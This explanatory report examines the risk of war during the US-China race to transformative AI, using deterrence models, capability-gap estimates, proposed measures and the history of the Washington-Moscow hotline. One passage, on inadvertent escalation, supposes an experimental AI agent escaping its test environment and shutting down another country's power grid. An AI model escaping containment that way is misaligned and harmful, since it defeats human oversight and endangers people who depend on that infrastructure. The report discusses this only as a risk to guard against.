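# Measures to keep the peace during the race to transformative AI

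## The race to transformative AI and the fear of war before it arrives

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet. The companies closest to building it are almost all American or Chinese, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national strength. Many strategists write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI would very probably be transformative, so their arguments also apply to transformative AI.

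Some of these strategists fear a war before anyone builds transformative AI. A government that expects to lose the race might attack its rival's AI projects while an attack could still help. A crisis over something else might also escalate because both governments were already anxious about AI. Diplomats and researchers have proposed measures to prevent such a war, including a line for reporting AI accidents and promises not to strike data centres.

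### Who is racing

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China has more developers, but they are smaller. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions and a changing group of dozens in China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, which makes the models popular abroad but hard to earn money from. China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

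Computer chips are Washington's main source of leverage. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026 was the second-tier H200, and that month the Commerce Department moved against Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Chinese state backs its own chip industry, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks is "probably many years behind".

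President Trump and Xi Jinping talk about the contest differently. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in the technology and promised to resist any global rules that would slow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI should not be a solo performance by one country. Beijing may not be running the same race. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model.

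### How close the two countries are

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of its index has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year.

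At the end of 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a gap of seven to eight months of progress at the recent pace. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, almost a year's worth of progress, even though outsiders could test the model.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI varied widely during 2026. In the spring the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American leaders. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of chatbots. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, so the headline overstated the result. By late November the American lead looked wider again. Tom's Hardware's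 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure, against 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. Part of the change came from the index itself, because its makers had just added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

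*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A gap of a few percent can be about the same size as a gap of seven months. On Epoch's scale, for example, the nine points between Gemini and Qwen are less than 6 percent of the higher score. Politicians can therefore cite accurate figures either to raise alarm or to reassure.

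ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives further reason to distrust any single estimate of the American lead. Epoch dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese firms seem to rush theirs out. The true lead is therefore probably longer. The article's guess is two months longer.

The other reason is that China's position depends on American inputs. American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of Chinese ones, and the think tank IFP estimates that this alone should put them about thirteen months ahead. IFP credits Chinese firms with making up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The evidence for that share is thin, as ChinaTalk concedes. If the estimate is roughly right, American firms and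 officials could widen the gap a good deal by cutting off access to models and chips, and both groups have begun to try. Chinese leaders could then see their country quickly fall from half a year behind to a full year behind because of decisions made in Washington and San Francisco.

### The window

The window is the period in which leaders believe transformative AI is near but nobody yet has it. Because it depends on what leaders believe, it could open well before the technology is close, or never open if they do not notice what is coming. Trump partly expressed this belief in his Shenzhen speech when he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, which is close to the definition of transformative AI.

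One reason to worry more about the race to transformative AI than about its arrival is that the outcome of the race is still open. Mazarr writes that if either government thinks the other is about to gain a decisive lead, it may fear economic, technological and military subjugation, and that great powers in that position have sometimes started wars to prevent it.

An attack could also still change who wins. An unfinished AI project depends on data centres, chips, electricity and a fairly small number of researchers, and a rival could sabotage or bomb some of these. Once the project succeeds, the same attack may come too late. Mazarr argues, in discussing threats of sabotage, that a country that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could use it to stop the attack. A government considering an attack therefore has a reason to hurry, which grows stronger the closer its rival seems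 to be to success.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how much uncertainty about rivals' progress matters. The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers it the main problem. During the Cold War each side could roughly count the other's missiles, but progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. Governments that cannot tell what a rival has tend to assume the worst. She concludes that the most dangerous moment for AGI is "less its arrival than the ambiguous interim", and that a fast approach that rivals can watch would be safer than a slow, opaque one.

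Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and he points to outside testing as an example. Companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months, but testers now typically get between a few days and a few weeks. He expects governments under the same pressure to cut corners too, with more at stake.

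The two also expect very different timelines. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, governments have about a year left to agree on anything. Kreps's timeline could give them decades, long enough for many crises and several changes of leader.

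The weakness in Kreps's case for speed is its assumption that governments can see test results and the scale of training runs well enough to track each other. American firms have new models for months before releasing them, and Chinese analysts cannot see what happens in that time.

Mazarr doubts that the window will look like this. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and new discoveries would still need years of testing and manufacture. Neither country would then gain mastery over the other in a single day, and there would be no obvious moment to strike. He adds that neither government now seems to expect a moment of strategic defeat. This is probably the best reason for calm, but it concerns only how the technology develops, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection,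 goes further and argues that even if a disarming strike with AGI is not technically feasible, a government could attack because it fears that a rival is about to carry one out.

Some evidence suggests that perceptions of the gap between American and Chinese AI don't track the facts well. When DeepSeek released a cheap and surprisingly strong model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and commentators announced that China had caught up. Nearly two years later, 80,000 Hours still put Chinese models about six months behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large an American lead would have to be for the country to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and she thinks that in practice the answer is always "larger". All of this evidence comes from the American side, and it is much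 harder to find out what China's leaders privately believe about the gap.

### "Super intelligence" in official texts

American government documents from late 2026 begin to use a new name for artificial intelligence. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump suggested calling it "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" makes it sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). His administration adopted the term within days. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has since become CAISSI, the name Lee and Hedlin use in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The extra S comes from the new term.

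In American official usage, an "SI incident" is an AI incident, and it could involve quite ordinary software. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that greatly outperforms people at most things, and Mazarr uses it in roughly that sense.

The White House said that China had agreed to the new term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text suggests otherwise. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their September summit. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council wrote "AI Dialogue".

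### The measures

Governments have agreed to only a few things. In November 2024 Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a line for telling the other government about a serious AI accident. As of 11 November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

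After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

The rest are proposals:

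- Openness about AI projects would have governments or companies declare their largest efforts, or publish test results and computing use, so that rivals have less to guess at.
- A non-attack pledge is a declared promise not to strike or sabotage a named class of targets, such as AI data centres; Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to pre-empt each other's progress.
- Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025, would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.
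- Resilience means hiding, spreading out and protecting AI facilities, and society more widely, until an attack would gain little.
- Shared gains would give the country that comes second enough of the benefit that losing the race becomes bearable.
- An agreed slowdown would have both countries hold back the most advanced work together.

This list doesn't include a treaty limiting AI, because most specialists doubt that one could work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, explain that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets.

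The hardest test of these measures comes when one government believes the other is a few months from winning. That government then has the most to lose by keeping a promise not to attack, and it may see a warning over the incident channel as a trick to buy time. Almost any of the measures can look sound while both governments expect the race to go on for years. Bessent told CNBC that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the Shenzhen understanding. He may be right, but no government has yet had to choose between such an understanding and losing, so it is unclear which of the measures would still work when one side seems about to win.

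## Crisis stability and racing pressure

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or thinks the other is about to. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. A country whose missiles are exposed may fire them in a crisis because it fears losing them, even if it would much rather avoid war. Missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find make everyone safer, because their owner can wait. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the only formal agreement on crisis stability follows this logic. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the incentive for a first nuclear strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one.

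Arms-race stability is the peacetime kind, and it holds when neither side can gain much by building more weapons, so neither feels it has to. Two rivals can have arms-race stability without crisis stability, or the reverse. The Cold War superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, but for most of that time neither could have disarmed the other, so neither had a good reason to shoot first. Two countries that froze their arsenals at ten exposed missiles each would not be racing, but in a crisis each would have a reason to shoot first. The AI race is plainly unstable in the peacetime sense, since progress in one country spurs the other on, but that does not tell us what would happen in a crisis.

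Deterrence means persuading a rival that would like to attack not to do so, by making it expect failure or punishment. Crisis stability can break down even when neither government wants to attack, if each is afraid of the other. Some weapons strengthen deterrence but weaken crisis stability. For example, a missile that could devastate the enemy but could not survive a first strike frightens the rival and also tempts its owner to use it early.

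### Three routes to war

A pre-emptive attack hits a rival that seems about to strike, whereas a preventive attack hits one that may have no such plans but that the attacker expects to be much stronger later. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur this distinction. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call an attack on a rival's unfinished AI project "preemptive", though it would be preventive by Mueller's definition.

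Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because of an accident or a misread event, without either side choosing it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, warns of risks including miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of fighting with AI, and systems that bypass the points at which a person could have stopped the escalation. An accident in a civilian laboratory might do as much harm. If an experimental AI agent in one country escaped its test environment and shut down part of another country's power grid, officials in the second country might have a few hours to decide whether it was an accident or the start of an attack.

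Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and he calls the historical evidence for this strong. Some leader always decides to fight, but an accident can still lead to war if it convinces one government that the other has already begun to attack.

### Striking first out of fear

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the problem of pre-emption in "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but the householder may fire because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar, knowing this, has a reason to fire too.

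A small model shows how strong the fear has to be. A government can strike or wait, and so can its rival. If both wait, the government loses nothing. It loses f if it strikes while the rival waits, s if it waits while the rival strikes, and b if both strike. Let q be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will strike. Then striking has an expected loss of (1 − q)f + qb, and waiting has an expected loss of qs. Striking is the better choice when

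q > f / (f + s − b)

Suppose f is 40, s is 100 and b is 80. The threshold is then 40/60, or about 0.67, so the government waits unless it thinks the chance of an attack is higher than that. If it puts the chance at 70 percent, it expects to lose 70 by waiting and 68 by striking, so it strikes. If its rival reasons the same way, both strike and each loses 80, though neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

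The difference s − b is how much less a government loses by striking at the same time as its rival than by being caught waiting. If better protection, such as submarines provide, reduces this difference from 20 to 5, the threshold rises to 40/45, or 0.89, and the government can hold back despite much more alarming news. A fall in f lowers the threshold. If a government believes it can strike deniably and with little loss, so that f is only 10 while s − b is still 20, it will strike at any q above 0.33.

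The model gives some reason for optimism about AI. Destroying a rival's data centres leaves its missiles, submarines and hackers intact, so the rival can still hit back at the attacker's own data centres. Striking first therefore gives the attacker little protection, and s − b should be small. Cyberattacks are the worrying exception, because a state may expect to lose little by launching one. A secret way into a rival's network is also useful only until the rival finds it, which is a reason to use it early.

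James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford with a chapter in the same RAND collection, thinks cyberattacks may also have a calming effect. A general who suspects that the enemy has penetrated his systems can't be sure that any complicated operation will work. If both sides have that doubt, both should be slower to start a conflict. Fearon guesses that leaders are unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike outside a crisis just because AI has improved their odds of success. He is more concerned about an intense crisis or the early days of a war, when each side fears that the other will strike first and better odds would add to the temptation to do so.

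### Striking before the balance shifts

The political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 article "War as a Commitment Problem" explains how war can start even when no one fears an imminent attack and both sides know everything about each other. If one side is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to keep a deal later, the deal can fail even though both sides prefer it to war. This is called a commitment problem.

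Count everything the two states are contending over as 1. The model needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the rising state would win a war today, so the declining state would win with chance 1 − p.
- p′ is the chance that the rising state would win a war later, after it has grown stronger.
- c is what a war would cost the declining state, measured in the same units as the stakes.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight of the future. The period before the balance shifts is worth 1 − δ of the total, and everything after it is worth δ.

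The declining state attacks if

1 − p − c > (1 − δ) + δ · max(0, 1 − p′ − c)

The left side is what the declining state expects from war now, which is its chance of winning minus its losses from fighting. The right side is the most it can hope for by waiting. The term 1 − δ assumes that the rising state gives up everything in the present to keep the peace, which is the most it could offer. Later, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting, which is 1 − p′ − c. If that number is negative, the declining state does better to give in and take nothing, which is why the right side includes a zero.

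In each of these cases p is 0.5, so a war today would be an even contest.

| Case | p′ | c | δ | Attack now | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Attacks |
| Small shift | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Waits |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Waits |
| Large shift, further off | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Waits |

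With a war cost of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state attacks once it expects p′ to be above roughly 0.58, so somewhat better than even odds for the rising state are enough to trigger an attack. Raising the cost of war helps, but for the large shift it has to reach 0.4, twice the value in the first case, before waiting is as good as attacking.

In the first case, both sides would prefer a deal to war. If the rising state permanently gave up 0.35 of the stakes, the declining state would get more than the 0.30 it expects from war, and the rising state would keep 0.65, compared with at most 0.5 from a war today. But once the rising state can win nine wars out of ten, it can take back the 0.35, and the declining state knows this from the start.

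Powell's declining state could also be the one that leads in AI. If one country had already built AGI and its rival were about to catch up, the leader's position would soon get worse, and by the same inequality it would be tempted to attack.

### Racing pressure

Racing pressure is the loss a government expects if its rival develops transformative AI first, weighted by how likely and how soon that seems. In Powell's model, a larger loss corresponds to a higher p′ and a nearer one to a higher δ. If δ drops from 0.9 to 0.6 because the shift in power is further off, the same loss no longer justifies an attack.

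Racing pressure also makes pre-emption more likely. Schelling's problem, as set out above, treats peace as free, but in an AI race a government may expect to lose something even if nobody attacks. Call that expected loss r, and assume that a strike would remove it. The threshold becomes

q > (f − r) / (f − r + s − b)

Suppose losing the race counts as a loss of 80, and the government sees a one-in-four chance of losing it soon. Then r is 20, and with the earlier figures the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5. If the chance of losing rises to one in two, r is 40 and the threshold is zero. The government would then strike a rival it knew to be peaceful, which is a preventive attack. Even before that point, less fear is enough to start a war under racing pressure, so a false alarm that both governments would have ignored in an ordinary year could become dangerous late in the race.

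### The argument that an AI race invites attack

The argument has five premises:

1. The first country to build transformative AI gains decisive power over the others.
2. The rival is close to building it.
3. An attack would delay the rival's project.
4. The attacker could bear the cost.
5. No credible deal could protect the loser instead.

Katzke and Futerman give one of the clearest versions of this argument, which they intend as a criticism of racing. People who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, say that artificial superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman do not endorse this claim. They argue that the same claim, if true, also suggests that racing could cause a war, because China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival and might well attack it before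 it was finished.

### Would the winner gain decisive power?

Katzke and Futerman think the leap in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and the new AI would also have to defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. Fearon disputes the second condition.

Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, won by the stronger side. Now it is more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation can outbid the other. A vast economic or conventional military lead, even one produced by AGI, does not decide the outcome.

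To escape this situation, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads all at once, and nobody could rehearse its thousands of steps under real conditions. The rival could also use decoys and hide submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A cyberattack on its command network would wear off unless a physical attack followed. Even against a perfect missile shield, a country could smuggle small bombs, as others smuggle drugs, into the enemy's cities.

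Fearon also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, no countermeasure would be good enough, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, including one's own, since no one could safely trust even their own government with such powers. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it does not prove the assumption wrong, and Fearon himself allows an exception for AI that could control people's minds.

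The argument is stronger on invasion than on other ways a government might lose. Mueller lists tools for manipulating an adversary's political system among the capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI, and the leaders of a one-party state might fear these as much as an army. Fearon expects AI propaganda to cause division and distrust, but thinks it "fanciful" that it could bring huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. His argument also assumes that the threatened country has time to respond. If AI improved one side's odds of a successful strike faster than the other could disperse its forces, the weaker side would be vulnerable for a while.

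Leaders also act on their own beliefs, even if those beliefs conflict with Fearon's argument. Mueller therefore recommends that the leading country avoid overselling AGI's power to an insecure rival. He concedes that this is hard, because the companies that talk most about AGI want to impress investors. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises that modestly support his view. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

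### Would the other side see defeat coming?

An attack makes sense only if the trailing government knows it is about to lose and finds losing unacceptable. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways an American project might avoid provoking a Chinese attack. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its power use, construction, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no margin for safety.

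Mueller also suggests that China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, take what it could of their work, and beat them at putting it to use. Such a "fast follower" would gain nothing from bombing the laboratories it was learning from. This strategy fits how many Chinese experts describe the competition, according to Mazarr. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* counters that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. That is reasonable, but they could still prefer to follow.

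A fast follower has to be able to copy the leader. Katzke and Futerman note that rivals can keep pace with an American project if espionage works, but may turn to force if it does not. Better security at American laboratories protects their lead, but it also removes one of Beijing's reasons to stay patient. Other efforts to cut China off from American models involve the same tradeoff to a lesser extent.

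Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company. The evidence on this is mixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If they still think this way, the private ownership of American AI offers little reassurance.

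### Would an attack work, and at what price?

In Powell's model, a war settles the dispute permanently. A strike on an AI project might only delay it, so the attacker would suffer the full damage of a war to gain a few months or years. Mazarr doubts that a strike could achieve even that. He writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war.

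His objection is much stronger against bombing than against sabotage. Mueller points out that an attacker can target whichever part of an AI programme the defender has neglected. Katzke and Futerman observe that the security a secret project needs may also make it more vulnerable, because it would concentrate the work in one place. Burdette and Demelash, two RAND researchers quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), answer that AI development should take place in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

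Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might think it could keep a limited attack from escalating. It could use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that Washington would not launch a full nuclear strike over some data centres. It might prefer that gamble to permanent subjection. The gamble is dangerous because, as in Fearon's auction, once both sides think their survival is at stake, both have reason to keep raising the risk, and a leader who understood this would hesitate.

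Mueller observes that an attack is harder to deter when the attacker loses almost nothing by trying, because even a tiny chance of success may then justify it. A covert attack might also go unpunished, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. And a country that is losing the race could welcome retaliation in kind, because the exchange would set the leader back more. Covert attacks usually do less damage, though, so a sabotage campaign that demands little of the attacker may also barely slow the leader. Mueller is less worried about a deliberate large strike, because leaders tend to avoid wars that they know to be very risky, but he notes that Japan's leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse.

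### Could the loser accept a promise instead?

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could promise never to use overwhelming AI power to threaten another country's survival. They find two main obstacles. The first is a sharper form of Powell's problem, because penalties that look severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich and strong. An aggressive government could behave well until it had the power, then break its word. The second is that intentions change. American presidents are replaced, and an adversary may suspect that even a well-meaning government would grow more ambitious once dominance was within reach.

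The usual remedy is to ensure that leaders suffer for breaking promises, for example by having them make the promises in public. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments can usually enforce good behaviour because a country has to keep dealing with them, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need them.

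They are more hopeful about reassurance when the rival is unsure. A government that doubts whether decisive power is possible, or whether the Americans would abuse it, needs only enough reassurance to believe that war is worse than waiting, perhaps just for the few years it expects to need to catch up. This seems right, and Beijing may well be in that position now. But its doubts should shrink as the technology gets closer, so promises would become less effective when the danger was greatest.

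Katzke and Futerman argue that a deal could hold if it rests on verification, meaning checks that would show whether the other side was still holding back. They don't rely on promises because, they write, no realistic commitment will change what a state has to gain or lose when its survival is at stake. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that puts the chance of the other's restraint at x expects 10x from holding back and 1 + x from racing, so it should hold back whenever x is above 1/9.

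That figure depends heavily on how bad both countries think a race would be. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need at least even odds that the other was holding back. If a government thought that winning alone was better than mutual restraint, it would race whatever its rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which a study publicised by RAND found could also arise in the race to AGI. In Katzke and Futerman's model, mutual restraint is better than winning alone because they assume that leaders take seriously the dangers of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a domestic takeover by whoever controls it. Verification alone would not stop leaders who dismiss those dangers from racing.

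### How likely is such a war?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Contrary to the usual view, Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI is more certain of what it stands to lose and has better weapons to defend it.

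According to Clark, the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, ties the risk of attack to four variables: the expected shift in power, how effective the available forms of attack would be, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. Clark concludes that explaining the possible power of AGI to national leaders could make an attack more likely.

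Mueller also thinks war is unlikely, and in 2025 he published an article with Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak called *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In his chapter, he argues that for AI to cause a war, it would have to give leaders a new reason to fight, and deterrence would then have to fail. Wars between states have been rare, particularly since 1945, even though many governments have always had motives for war, but most writing about AI and war focuses on the motive. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world far more dangerous.

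These judgements are opinions about something that has never happened, and experts disagree widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the range and supporters of MAIM's sabotage threats at the high end. The sceptics have the stronger argument about a large, deliberate attack under present conditions, because such an attack depends on all five premises and several are doubtful. But they have said much less about a crisis that begins over Taiwan or some other dispute when racing pressure is already high. In such a crisis, a government could decide to strike first because it thought an attack on it was probably coming, even if it did not believe all five premises.

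### Which measures act on which route

Patell and Guest distinguish between conveying information and changing what a state can or wants to do. If two governments are heading for war because each misjudges the other, accurate information is enough. If one of them would have an incentive to break its word later, information will not help, and a measure has to change that incentive or remove the option of breaking its word. Protecting against accidents is a separate task, since accidents can happen even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

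The two models show which quantity each of the proposed measures is meant to change.

| Measure | What it is meant to change | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Stops an accident from pushing up q | Inadvertent, pre-emptive |
| Human control over nuclear use | Keeps a machine's error from starting a nuclear exchange | Inadvertent |
| Openness about AI projects | Corrects mistaken estimates of q and p′ | Pre-emptive, preventive |
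| Threat of sabotage | Makes a bid for dominance less attractive in the first place | Preventive |
| Non-attack pledge | Lowers q, if the other side believes it | Pre-emptive, preventive |
| Resilience | Shrinks s − b and the delay that an attack would cause | Pre-emptive, preventive |
| Shared gains | Raises what the loser can expect later | Preventive |
| Agreed slowdown | Lowers p′ or postpones the shift | Preventive |

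Some measures, most clearly openness, can do harm on one route while helping on another. If Beijing believes that p′ is 0.9 and the truth is 0.55, showing it the truth leads it to wait instead of attack. If the truth is 0.9, openness removes its remaining doubt. A threat of sabotage may discourage a bid for dominance, but it also gives the other side a reason to expect an attack, which raises q. Mueller notes a similar conflict between protection and reassurance, since a country that hardens its data centres cannot also offer their vulnerability as proof of its good intentions.

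Measures against accidents have fewer of these drawbacks, and neither government has to give up its chance of winning to adopt them, which is probably why they came first. The arrangements that Washington and Beijing had reached by November 2026 (talks, an incident channel still in preparation, and statements about human control) deal mostly with accidents and the fear of surprise, and none of them commits the winner of the race to anything.

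## Hotlines and AI incident channels

A hotline is a communication link between two governments that either side can use at any hour without arranging it in advance. It needs working equipment, staff on duty around the clock, and an agreement on who receives a message and whom they alert.

Journalists also use "hotline" for several other things. One is a call between two leaders, which is usually planned, with aides settling the time and most of the content beforehand. Another is a deconfliction line, which connects military units operating close together so that they don't collide or shoot at each other by mistake. American and Russian officers set one up over Syria in 2015, but they had no say in whether their countries went to war. A third is a duty to notify, which is a promise to tell the other government about certain events, by whatever means. Two governments can have a hotline without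 such a duty, and then neither has to tell the other about those events.

Washington and Beijing have published no duty to use the incident channel that they agreed on in September 2026.

### What a message has to do

Inadvertent escalation often starts with a misread event. A message can stop it only if it arrives before the other government has acted, reaches someone with the power to hold back a response, and convinces that person.

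During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages travelled slowly. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that he handed his telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the Western Union office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Modern hotlines deliver messages in seconds. After an AI accident, the delay is more likely to come from finding out what happened, because the company whose system has escaped may learn of it later than the victim does.

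The person who answers a hotline call must be able to reach the leaders who are weighing a response. The caller needs permission to reveal embarrassing facts and a way to shut down the AI system.

Being believed is harder, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Suppose officials find a break-in and put the chance that it was a deliberate attack at 60 percent. The other government denies it. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would do so 95 times in 100, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

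0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.59

The denial barely changes the estimated chance that the attack was deliberate. A message is stronger evidence of innocence the more a guilty government would lose by sending it. Suppose the other government also hands over a list of every machine the intruder touched and every way back in that it left behind. A guilty government would lose access it had worked to get, so perhaps only 10 in 100 would do this, compared with 80 in 100 innocent ones. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls to 0.06 / 0.38, or about 16 percent.

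### The American-Soviet hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the planned AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real link, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build in June 1963, was a pair of teleprinters. Each side received a written text and had time to think before replying.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow may have been most useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. The message was true, it reached the Soviet leadership quickly, and Soviet ships in the area could check it against what the planes did.

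In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said publicly that this was false, and the invasion continued. The line worked, as it had in 1967, but the dispute did not come from a misunderstanding that messages could clear up.

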